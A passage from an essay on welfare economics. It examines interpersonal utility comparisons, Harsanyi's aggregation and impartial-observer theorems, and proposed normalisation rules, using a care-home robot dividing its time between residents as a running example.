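In the paper, everyone reports utilities between the same two limits, but its authors stress that this doesn't make the utilities comparable. They are right, since Ana's and Ben's numbers both ran from 0 to 1 and the problem remained. In their main theorem, they show that with a good enough model of how society works, some policy comes as close as we like to the greatest possible welfare. The theorem would still hold if half the population used only a tenth of the permitted range, but the policy would then mostly serve the other half.

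### We do it every day

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert he can't attend and wanting to give it to a friend. He will surely consider which friend would enjoy it most. The robot's free hour is much like the ticket. Most people would think it odd to say that nobody could have any idea whether Ana or Ben would enjoy the hour more.

In a passage that Narens and Luce quote, the economist I. M. D. Little argues that only someone who doubted the existence of other minds could claim that minds can't be compared. If a man's behaviour is evidence that he has a mind, it is also evidence of what state his mind is in. When we call someone habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than people usually are, so we are already comparing him with others. If he looked and acted miserable for years, and all his friends agreed that he was,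 Little thinks it would be nonsense to suggest that he might be the happiest of men.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that we know nothing about how other people feel, but it helps less with adding utilities, because Little's examples compare levels and a sum needs comparable units. Behaviour is evidence about units too. For example, Ben may smile broadly when the robot comes in while Ana barely looks round. But people differ in how much they show, so a robot that judged by smiles would favour the more expressive resident.

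Narens and Luce raise a different doubt. As two people get to know each other, they agree more and more often about which of them wants something more, and this makes it look as if they have discovered a fact. Narens and Luce prove that they could agree perfectly without having done so. Suppose that Ana imagines Ben's feelings as ten times as strong as his own numbers suggest, and Ben imagines Ana's as a tenth as strong as hers. Then, for any outcome a for Ana and any outcome b for Ben,

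u(a) ≥ 10 × u(b) exactly when u(a)/10 ≥ u(b)

Ana uses the left-hand test and Ben uses the right-hand one, so they never disagree. They would still agree with each other if Ana used a rate of a tenth and Ben used a rate of ten, but their shared verdicts would be different. Narens and Luce show that the rate remains undetermined even if Ana and Ben also agree about which combinations of outcomes are better for them jointly, judging these by adding their utilities. They may agree only because one of them proposed a rate and the other accepted it.

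The proof shows only that agreement isn't enough to establish a fact, so there may still be one. Comparing the rates agreed by three residents could provide further evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that one of his units is worth two of hers, and Ben and Edith agree that one of hers is worth three of his. If they have all discovered something real, Ana and Edith should separately conclude that one of Edith's units is worth six of Ana's. If each pair has only reached a compromise, there is no reason to expect that rate.

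People also make comparisons that nobody else has to agree with. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that someone deciding whether to have therapy or get an education is choosing between future selves with different minds. Someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is also comparing two minds. Pivato concludes that people who can do this can plausibly compare at least some other minds. A sceptic will answer that she remembers being a teenager but has never been Ben. That difference is real, but memory is not always reliable, and few people would say this makes it meaningless to ask whether therapy made someone happier.

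### A range instead of a rate

Sen asked whether the Emperor Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Almost everyone would say no, though nobody knows how many units of another Roman's utility equal one unit of Nero's. Suppose, for illustration, that 500,000 people each lost as many units on their own scales as Nero gained on his. For the fire to raise total utility, one of his units would have to be worth more than 500,000 of theirs. We can reject that without knowing whether the true rate was a half or five.

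Pivato compares two people, Zara and Juan. Zara, her family and her friends are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family and friends are in a concentration camp or dying of a haemorrhagic fever. Few would dispute that Zara is better off. If both lived in similar comfort, it might be impossible to say who was better off. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions.

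Sen turned this idea into a method called partial comparability. The designer states a range of exchange rates between people's units, rather than a single rate. The robot ranks one option above another only if its total is higher at every rate in the range, so it can leave some options unranked. In Roberts's version, a number b between 0 and 1 sets the range, so that nobody's unit is worth less than b times anybody else's. Units are fully comparable at b = 1, and the comparisons disappear as b approaches 0.

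For the free hour, let k be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's is worth. The totals, in Ana's units, are 1 for A, 0.6 + 0.7k for C and k for B:

| k | A | C | B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.67 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | C |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.5 | C |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 | B |

Splitting the hour is best whenever k is between about 0.57 and 2. The robot can therefore split the hour without knowing k more exactly if the staff are confident that neither resident's unit is worth more than 1.5 times the other's. If they can only say that neither is worth more than twice the other, the robot can't rank A against C.

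### A cushion and a broken hip

The method is more useful when one person has much more at stake. Suppose Ana wants a cushion from the next room just as Ben tries to stand up on a wet floor. If the robot fetches the cushion, Ben will fall and break his hip. The robot can't settle this with the rule that a change is an improvement only if nobody loses, because Ana loses her cushion if the robot helps Ben.

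Put each resident on a scale where 1 is a comfortable afternoon and 0 is a broken hip. Suppose a standard gamble shows that Ana would accept a risk of breaking her own hip of at most 1 in 1,000 to get the cushion. Her afternoon without it then has a utility of 0.999. If w is the number of Ben's units that one of Ana's is worth, the losses in Ben's units are

Robot helps Ben: Ana loses 0.001w

Robot fetches the cushion: Ben loses 1

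The robot should fetch the cushion only if w is greater than 1,000. If Robbins's man from another civilisation claimed that Ana's caste feels everything ten times as intensely as Ben's, the robot could accept this and still help Ben. Even if Ana were a thousand times as sensitive as Ben, like the mind Jevons imagined, the two options would tie.

A real robot would rarely know that Ben was going to fall. If he has a 5% chance of falling without help, and no chance if the robot steadies him, his expected loss without help is 0.05 and the cut-off for w drops to 50. A designer can still tell the robot to help him if she is sure that w is between 1/20 and 20, but not if she is only sure that it is between 1/100 and 100.

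These limits are judgments. They don't come from anybody's choices between gambles, and Robbins would presumably have called them conventional too. But they are much easier to agree on than an exact rate. If one member of staff thinks w is a half and another thinks it is three, they can still agree that it is below 20.

When the range doesn't settle a choice, what the robot should do depends on why there is a range. Pivato distinguishes two explanations. There may be a true rate that we don't know, in which case the robot could look for more evidence. Or there may be no true rate, except where the difference between two people is obvious, and then more evidence won't help.

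Roberts mentions another way to handle an unknown rate, which is to estimate the expected difference between the totals. This resembles how the robot handles any other uncertainty, but the result depends on whose units are used. Suppose the designer thinks that one of Ben's units is equally likely to be worth ten of Ana's or a tenth of one. On average it is worth 5.05 of hers, so the totals in her units are 1 for A, 5.05 for B and about 4.1 for C, and Ben gets the hour. But the same beliefs imply that one of Ana's units is worth 5.05 of Ben's on average. In his units, the totals are 5.05 for A, 1 for B and about 3.7 for C, and Ana gets the hour. The designer therefore needs a common unit before she can take the average.

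## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding utilities?

On Harsanyi's view, a designer who wants her robot to choose consistently for other people has to add up their utilities, even if she has never found a common unit. Earlier utilitarians gave little argument for adding utilities. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, observes that Bentham just tells his readers to sum the numbers, and that Mill says little more than that each person's happiness is a good to that person.

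Harsanyi opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood attack by economists of Vilfredo Pareto's school. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with any function that suited one's own value judgments. Harsanyi argued that a few modest conditions on those judgments imply that the function must be a sum of utilities.

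### The aggregation theorem

Call whoever ranks the options for the whole group the planner. In the care home, this is the robot, or the designer who writes its ranking. Harsanyi assumed that

- each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the planner's preferences satisfy them too;
- whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

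It follows that the planner's utility for any option x has the form

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + constant

Here uᵢ is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of person i and wᵢ is a fixed weight. The constant affects no choice.

The free hour shows why this holds. Suppose that the robot could also stay on its charger (option N), which is worth 0 to both residents. Set U(N) = 0, and write a for U(A) and b for U(B). Now compare two gambles:

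First: 50% C, 50% N

Second: 30% A, 35% B, 35% N

The split hour has a utility of 0.6 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. The first gamble is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to Ana, and so is the second, which gives her a 30% chance of a whole hour. Both gambles are worth 0.35 to Ben. Since neither resident has a preference, the planner can't have one either:

0.5 × U(C) = 0.3a + 0.35b, so U(C) = 0.6a + 0.7b

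The planner's utility for C is Ana's utility times a plus Ben's utility times b. We could repeat this for any other way of dividing the hour. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the general result by similar substitutions, using two people who like different fruit. In their account, the adding comes mainly from probability theory. An expected utility is already a sum over chances, and the unanimity condition turns it into a sum over people. (They also note that Harsanyi's proof silently assumed that people's outcomes can occur in any combination. The theorem holds without this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit.)

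The theorem excludes some rules that look reasonable. Suppose a designer scores each outcome by the utility of the worse-off resident and has the robot maximise the expected score. The first gamble scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If we improve the second gamble to 32% A, 37% B and 31% N, it still scores 0, because at least one resident always goes without. The robot therefore picks the first gamble, although both residents prefer the second, which gives Ana an expected utility of 0.32 instead of 0.3 and Ben 0.37 instead of 0.35.

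Harsanyi's 1955 condition was only about indifference, so it leaves the signs of the weights open. A robot that gave Ben a weight of 1 and Ana a weight of −1 would be indifferent whenever both residents were, and it would satisfy every premise. Adding that the planner must prefer whatever everyone prefers rules out negative weights, but still allows the robot to give Ben a weight of 0 if it gives Ana a positive one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger condition, on which the planner must prefer an option if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Ana prefers A to N and Ben is indifferent, so Ana's weight, a, must be positive. By the same reasoning about B and N, Ben's weight, b, must be positive too.

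### Any of the three options can win

Even with positive weights, the theorem doesn't determine how the robot spends the hour. The three options are worth a, 0.6a + 0.7b and b to the planner, so the best one depends on the ratio of the weights:

| b/a | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 4/7 | A (Ana's hour) |
| Between 4/7 and 2 | C (split) |
| Above 2 | B (Ben's hour) |

The robot is indifferent between A and C when b/a is 4/7, because then 0.4a = 0.7b, and between C and B when b/a is 2, because then 0.3b = 0.6a. We found the same limits for the rate of exchange between Ben's units and Ana's. Here, though, the ratio describes the planner's preferences and needn't correspond to any fact about the residents.

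We could find the ratio by giving the planner a standard gamble. Suppose she is indifferent between sending the robot to Ana for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of sending it to Ben and a 20% chance of no visit for anyone. Then a = 0.8b, the ratio is 1.25, and she should split the hour. A colleague who is indifferent at 40% has a ratio of 2.5 and should send the robot to Ben, yet both satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

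Harsanyi compared this with probability. Just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she lacks the evidence to do so objectively, a rational planner must act as if she compared people's utilities. The comparison is apt, but it also shows how little he had established, since someone can be perfectly consistent while giving a 99% probability to the Earth being flat, and a planner can be just as consistent while treating Ben's hour as worth a thousandth of Ana's.

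This freedom doesn't conflict with Arrow and Sen's proof that without comparisons between people one person must dictate, because Arrow and Sen looked for a single rule that would work for every possible set of individual preferences. Weymark's 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* explains that Harsanyi's theorems assume one given set of preferences and one ranking by the planner, so the theorem doesn't connect the weights for one set of preferences to the weights for another. If Ben loses interest in half-hour visits and his 0.7 drops to 0.3, the planner may adopt entirely new weights without breaking any of the conditions.

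### Are the premises as harmless as they look?

The essay *Harsanyi's trick* uses package holidays to argue that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding utilities. Suppose that a holiday's value depends only on how remote it is and how long it lasts, each measured from 0 to 1. A travel agency also sells lotteries between holidays, and we assume that a lottery's value, remoteness and duration are each the average of its prizes', weighted by probability. If the most remote trip with no time at the destination is as good as the longest stay at home, and both are better than no holiday, then every holiday's value must be its remoteness plus its duration.

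This can't be right, because we could have measured remoteness in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and the value can't equal the sum on both scales. The mistake lies in combining the assumptions, which together make a coin toss between staying at home and travelling 10,000 kilometres exactly as good as a 5,000-kilometre trip of the same duration. Anyone who cares most about the first few thousand kilometres would disagree.

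The example is a good warning, but it uses distances, and a scale in kilometres doesn't determine how remote a lottery is. Ana does have preferences about lotteries. Her half-hour has a utility of 0.6 because she would exchange it for a 60% chance of the hour, so averaging is correct for her by construction. The essay is still right that the premises are demanding in combination, since they require a planner who cares about nothing in a gamble except each person's expected utility.

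The essay recommends a way to justify adding utilities without using gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a version of it that Marcus Fleming proved in 1952 and Harsanyi later adopted. Its main premise, separability, is that a choice affecting only two people shouldn't depend on how anyone else is doing. Suppose the home judges Ana's first ten minutes with the robot to be worth as much as Ben's first five, and also as much as his next eight. Ben's thirteen minutes then count as two units. If such judgments never depend on Edith's situation, and a few technical conditions hold for at least three people, then the home can rank any two ways of sharing the robot's time by counting units.

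People will reject separability if they think Ben's visits matter more when Edith is better off than he is. Others may find separability easier to accept than Harsanyi's premises about gambles. In either case, the home itself has made the comparison between Ana and Ben, by judging that Ben's five minutes are worth Ana's ten.

### An equal chance of being Ana or Ben

In a short paper of 1953, Harsanyi had already suggested where a planner might get her comparisons. She should ask what she would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If she imagines being Ana, she must rank the options as Ana does, a condition called the principle of acceptance. By the impartial-observer theorem, if her own preferences between these imagined positions also satisfy the axioms, she will rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

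To apply it, she has to put Ana's situations and Ben's on one scale. Suppose she thinks that the best position is being Ana with the whole hour and the worst is being Ben, who is often in pain, without a visit. Standard gambles give her these (invented) numbers for the positions:

| | No visit | Half an hour | Whole hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Being Ben | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

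She had to supply only the first and last columns. The middle one follows from the principle of acceptance, because half an hour takes Ana 60% of the way from her worst position to her best and takes Ben 70% of the way. With an equal chance of being either resident,

A: ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5

C: ½ × (0.88 + 0.35) = 0.615

B: ½ × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6

The first observer narrowly prefers to split the hour. A second observer might agree with her on everything except the value of being Ben with the hour, which the second puts at 0.65. The second observer then scores C at about 0.668 and B at 0.675, so she gives Ben the whole hour.

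John Rawls asked a similar question but thought that someone who didn't know her place in society should make the worst position as good as possible. Under that rule, Ben gets the hour in the first table, because his 0.5 is the best that the worst-off resident can get. (Rawls was concerned with social classes, not with how to spend a single afternoon.) Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility, so a large enough gain to Ana can outweigh Ben's loss, even though Ben is worse off than Ana either way.

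How could anyone know whether it is better to be Ana without a visit or Ben with one? Harsanyi's answer in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* is that psychological laws explain why people's utilities differ. He writes the utility of person i in position Aᵢ as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ lists the features of that person's genes, upbringing and experience that shape what satisfies him. The function V is the same for everybody. We know little about it and will make mistakes, particularly about people from other cultures, but Harsanyi insists that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless.

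That is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty. It works less well against the argument that choices can't determine a common unit, because a law that only predicted choices couldn't determine one either. V has to describe something more than choice, such as how intensely people feel, and a planner who knew that could compare the residents without imagining that she might be one of them. The thought experiment is a good test of her impartiality, but it doesn't tell her what it is like to be Ben.

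### A sum of utilities or a sum of well-being?

A utilitarian wants to add up amounts of well-being, but both theorems concern utilities derived from preferences between gambles. Sen accepted the proofs but objected to Harsanyi's interpretation of them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen's verdict that the first theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and that the second is "primarily a representation theorem". Weymark later stated the objection formally, arguing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs an interval scale.

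In an example adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, a planner satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises without being a utilitarian. Suppose half an hour does either resident 5 units of good and a whole hour does either 10. Both residents are equally cautious, so each one's utility is the square root of the good they get. The planner gives their utilities equal weight.

| | Total good | Total utility |
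|---|---|---|
| Split the hour | 5 + 5 = 10 | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 |
| One resident gets it all | 10 + 0 = 10 | √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 |

A utilitarian would be indifferent, but this planner prefers to split the hour. She is a prioritarian, someone who gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is.

Harsanyi never really answered this. He replied that Sen would have us choose exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to call ourselves utilitarians, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". But the planner in the table doesn't choose as a utilitarian would, if there is such a thing as the good she is ranking. Sen thought there was such a thing, and that we know about it by introspection.

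Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point but still value the theorem because it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. If gambling her well-being on double or nothing is just as good for a person as keeping it, the planner should also be neutral about inequality, and utilitarianism follows. If caution is better for her, the planner should be a prioritarian. So we could complete the argument for utilitarianism by showing that neutrality about risks to well-being is correct. Broome calls this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis and thinks it implausible at first sight, since few of us would advise a friend that double or nothing is as good as what she has.

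The connection also creates a difficulty for a robot that relies on the residents' actual preferences. Edith and Frank get the same good from the robot's company, but the half-hour has a utility of 0.5 for Edith and 0.8 for the more cautious Frank. If their weights are e and f, an impartial planner shouldn't mind which of them gets a whole hour, so e = f. She shouldn't mind which gets half an hour either, so 0.5e = 0.8f. No positive weights satisfy both equations. When people differ in their attitudes to risk, a planner can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also treat equal amounts of good equally.

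Gustafsson and Kowalczyk avoid this by ranking gambles according to what is good for each person instead of what each person prefers. The same attitude to risk must then be correct for everyone, which they admit sounds incredible. They suggest that if there has to be a single attitude, neutrality is the natural choice because of its symmetry. That gives some reason to choose neutrality, but a designer could equally decide to give up one of the premises.

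### Two replies to the objection

Broome replies that we compare benefits to different people by judging how much each one counts, rather than by measuring the benefits first. When we judge that Ben's hour counts for more than Ana's, we also determine that it is the greater benefit. If the staff decide that the two hours count equally, then a = b, and on this view the hours are equally large benefits. The moral judgments that the staff make anyway then settle comparisons that nobody could make by looking into the residents' minds.

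On Broome's proposal, the size of a benefit can no longer explain why it counts. A utilitarian would like to send the robot to Ben because he gains more, but if "gains more" just means that his gain counts for more, she has given no reason. The proposal also leaves no room for the disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians. A prioritarian who gives Ben's hour double weight because he is in pain doesn't think the hour does him twice as much good, but on the proposal her judgment means that it does. To avoid this, Broome would have to exclude judgments that rest on anything besides the size of the benefit, and he would already need to know the size to do that.

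Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark, discussing only comparisons within one person's life. She argues that the word "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. She imagines people moving cubic boxes. They can all see which boxes are bigger, but if one of them asks whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer, because "twice as big" could refer to the box's side length, face area or volume. Similarly, earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't determine which differences between lives were equal. Harsanyi was therefore free to make the word precise, and he showed that on one reasonable definition, a form of utilitarianism is true.

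This reply works only if no other scale is a better candidate for what "well-being" means. Greaves considers a few alternatives, such as counting the steps between a person's states of happiness or measuring whatever in the brain makes people happy. She doubts that such physical measures would reflect how much a change matters, whereas preferences between gambles, or rankings of gambles by how good they are for someone, are at least about what matters. She agrees that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" already referred to one of the other scales.

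For a hedonist designer, Frank's 0.8 is arguably the wrong number, because half an hour gives him half the pleasure of an hour. Greaves's argument is more helpful to a designer who has no scale like pleasure and may say openly that she is defining amounts of good by gambles. Even then, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of utilities. Defining amounts of good for each person separately doesn't tell us what weights to use.

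### Tossing a coin for one ticket

Many people would reject the theorem because of what it implies about fairness. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose the home has one concert ticket, and giving it to Ana would be exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better than handing the ticket to one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance.

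A planner who satisfies the axioms can't agree. If she is indifferent between the two recipients, then by independence she can swap one for the other in any gamble without making it better or worse. A toss between Ana and Ben is therefore as good as a toss between Ben and Ben, which is just giving him the ticket. She is allowed to toss the coin but has no reason to. If Ben's enjoyment counts for even 1% more than Ana's, the toss scores 1.005 and giving him the ticket scores 1.01, so she must not toss. The example challenges the assumption that the planner should satisfy the same axioms as a person choosing for herself. It doesn't challenge the unanimity condition, since Ana and Ben disagree about whether to toss.

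In the title of his 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Diamond's planner prefers tossing a coin to giving Ana the ticket, so to be consistent, the planner must explain why it isn't better to toss again if Ana wins. The planner can answer that Ben has now had his chance. But then "Ana gets the ticket after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ana gets the ticket", and once we list these outcomes separately, a preference for tossing no longer conflicts with independence.

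This preserves the planner's axioms, but the problem now lies with the unanimity condition. If neither resident cares how the robot decides, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, so the planner must be indifferent too. Fairness can then count only if it matters to Ana or Ben. It usually does, since people tend to resent losing a draw less than being passed over, and a robot that included this in their utilities would often toss the coin. But anyone who thinks it unfair to always favour Ana, even if Ben never finds out, has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

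Concern for equal results is a more direct objection to the unanimity condition. Suppose that in one coin toss, both residents get half an hour on heads and neither gets anything on tails. In another, only Ana gets half an hour on heads and only Ben does on tails. Each resident has the same chance of a visit in both tosses, so the condition requires the planner to treat the tosses as equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof relies on a step of this kind. But only the first toss guarantees that the residents end up equal. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition. They will accept that a planner may sometimes go against what everyone prefers.

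### What a designer may take from the theorem

A designer who accepts the premises can put Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.7 into the sum as they stand. She needn't square them, multiply them together or take the smaller one, because Harsanyi's theorem requires the planner's utility to increase linearly with each resident's. She still has to choose a positive weight for each person, which in a home with two residents means choosing a single ratio. The theorem doesn't determine whether that ratio should be 1 or 3. She also can't call the total an amount of well-being unless she defends Bernoulli's hypothesis or adopts it as a definition.

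The residents also have to satisfy the theorem's premises. If Ana makes the choices that Allais described, she has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and the designer must either correct her preferences or do without the theorem. The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people, so the designer can't use it to decide whether the home should admit another resident.

Finally, everyone has to agree about the probabilities. Suppose that the robot offers to draw lots for the whole hour, and Ana and Ben each feel 90% sure of winning. Each then values the draw at 0.9, so both prefer it to splitting the hour, which is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. But they can't both be right about their chances. If the draw is fair, it is worth only 0.5 to each of them, and both would be better off sharing the hour. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority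 over their own tastes but not over the facts. A robot that accepted this would use the residents' utilities but its own probabilities, and would split the hour even though both prefer the draw.

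## Which common scales have been proposed?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the designer to choose how much one of Ben's units counts relative to one of Ana's. She could follow her own moral sense, but most people would rather have a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules, each of which treats something as equally large for everyone, such as the gap between a person's worst and best outcomes, the smallest change she can notice, or a year of full health.

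### From worst to best

The simplest rule gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and her best a 1, and then adds up everyone's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from a set of axioms. An outcome x gets the score

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The staff member who questioned Ana and Ben had already scaled their answers this way, so the totals under the rule are still 1 for options A and B and 1.3 for option C. The robot therefore splits the hour.

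Dhillon and Mertens give an argument for making those two distances equal. They start from Arrow's conditions, which no rule can meet in full. They say their main change is to drop the part of Arrow's second condition that makes the strength of people's preferences irrelevant. Only the 0-to-1 rule satisfies the revised conditions.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one premise to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, the planner must be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst. Suppose that swapping one gamble for another is as good for Ana as raising that chance from 50% to 70%. Her preference then has a strength of 0.2, and an opposite preference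 of Ben's with the same strength cancels it out.

There is also a practical argument for the 0-to-1 rule. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that if people report their own utilities and the robot adds them up, whoever reports the biggest numbers gets everything. Under the rule, Ben gains nothing by multiplying his answers by ten.

Karni and Weymark admit that they are making a normative judgment, and that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Many people would accept this as a principle of equality, but it doesn't show that Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake this afternoon.

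### An option nobody would choose

Suppose the robot could also spend the hour testing the fire alarm outside Ana's door (option D). Ben's room is too far away for him to hear it, so for him D is the same as no visit. Ana dreads the noise so much that she is indifferent between no visit for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of option A and a 20% chance of D. Her utility for D is therefore −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

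| | A (Ana's hour) | C (split) | B (Ben's hour) | D (alarm test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before rescaling | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −4 |
| Ana, rescaled | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after rescaling | 1 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 0 |

The robot now gives Ben the whole hour, although it was never going to test the alarm and neither resident has changed their mind about A, B or C. The alarm has stretched Ana's scale, so the difference between a whole hour and no visit has shrunk from 1 to 0.2 for her but is still 1 for Ben.

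Ana could get her half-hour back by falsely saying that the alarm was no worse than an hour alone. Her scale would then shrink again, and option C would win with 1.3. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every way of rescaling utilities depends on irrelevant alternatives and is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator or ignores unanimous preferences.

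Some philosophers would rather equalise the variance of people's utilities, the average squared distance from their mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends this as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. Equalising variance has the advantage of using all of a person's utilities instead of only the two extremes. To do it, we divide each resident's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Without option D, the standard deviations are 0.411 for Ana and 0.419 for Ben, and the split hour wins easily. With option D, they are 1.995 and 0.438. The split hour then scores 1.90 and Ben's hour scores 2.28, so adding option D changes the robot's choice here too.

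Unlike the 0-to-1 rule, equalising variance also has the fault of depending on how the options are listed. If the staff listed the alarm test twice, once for the morning and once for the afternoon, Ana's variance would change again.

### Which outcomes belong on the scale?

A designer might want to leave out D because A is better for Ana and no worse for Ben. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a ranking that does something similar. It sets each person's scale by the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved for one person without making someone else worse off. D isn't on the frontier, so on this scale the robot would split the hour again.

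The problem returns if the example changes slightly. Suppose the robot has an option E, in which it sits with Ben and plays loud music. E is worth 1.01 to Ben and −4 to Ana. No option is better for Ben, so E is on the frontier and stretches Ana's scale just as the alarm did. Ben's hour then beats the split hour by about 1.79 to 1.61.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) study what a planner should be allowed to take into account, and prove that two versions of the 0-to-1 rule follow from slightly different weakenings of Arrow's conditions. One version scales each person's utilities over the options available now, and the other over every option that could arise in that setting. Under the first version, a new option doesn't change the result if, for each person, some gamble on the old options is equally good. Adding an alarm test worth 0.3 to Ana would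 therefore not change the result, but adding the one worth −4 does, because no other option is as bad for her.

Setting each person's 0 and 1 using only the available options can lead to terrible choices. If the robot can either fetch Ana's cushion or stop Ben from falling and breaking his hip, the cushion takes Ana from 0 to 1 and the robot's help takes Ben from 0 to 1, so the totals are equal. If Edith also wanted a cushion and the robot could carry both, fetching the cushions would total 2 and helping Ben would total 1, so the robot would let Ben fall.

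Peitler and Schlag discuss a similar example, which they credit to Pearce. Four kindergarten children would each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child were left to die of a curable illness. Their solution is a scale that includes possibilities such as the death of each of the other four. On that scale, one more toy is worth almost nothing to a child, so the planner saves the fifth.

The wider scale would also make the robot stop Ben's fall. It would include the alarm every day, whether or not a test was due, so the robot's choice about the free hour wouldn't change from day to day. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are possible, and the scale will depend heavily on the worst of them. If Ana is more afraid of dying than Ben is, relative to how much each of them cares about ordinary pleasures, her preferences about visits will count for less than his. It is hard to see why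 her fear should make the robot less likely to spend the hour with her.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the narrow scale for bargaining and the wide one for public policy. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. A care robot that faces both kinds of problem would need a further rule for when to use each scale.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

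The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a different unit in 1881: the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He took it as a first principle, which can't be proved, that this increase is the same size for everyone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives an example of such thresholds. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in coffee best may not be able to tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, but may still prefer 2 to 1.9.

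Ng argues that Edgeworth's principle follows from a weaker one. If half the population is noticeably better off and nobody in the other half is noticeably worse off, that counts as an improvement. Now suppose that half the residents gain an amount right at the threshold and the other half lose the same amount. A slightly larger gain and smaller loss would make the change an improvement, and a slightly smaller gain and larger loss would make it a change for the worse. So at the threshold, assuming that there are no sudden jumps, total welfare stays the same. Two such changes, measured in these threshold amounts, give

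| | Ana | Edith | Frank | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects total welfare, so Ana's gain of two units must balance Ben's loss of two. The same argument applies to any other pair of residents, so everybody's units count equally. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa reached a related result in 2019, in which a person's weight is the inverse of her smallest noticeable difference.

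Ng calls his principle compelling, and it seems harmless when applied once, but the losses it allows can add up. Suppose the home makes Ana and Edith noticeably better off every day, while Frank and Ben each lose an amount just too small to notice. Under the principle, every day is an improvement, but after a hundred days Frank and Ben have lost a great deal. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would have objected long before then, and so has a reason to reject the principle itself.

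The unit also favours people with fine perception. Suppose Ana can distinguish ten levels of pleasure between no visit and a whole hour, and Ben can distinguish twenty-five. If we keep the proportions from the standard gambles, the totals are

A: 10 + 0 = 10

C: 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 25 = 23.5

B: 0 + 25 = 25

Ben gets the whole hour. This is right if he notices more levels because his pleasure covers a wider range, but he may just be better at telling similar feelings apart, which Edgeworth's principle doesn't account for.

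### Being Ana or being Ben

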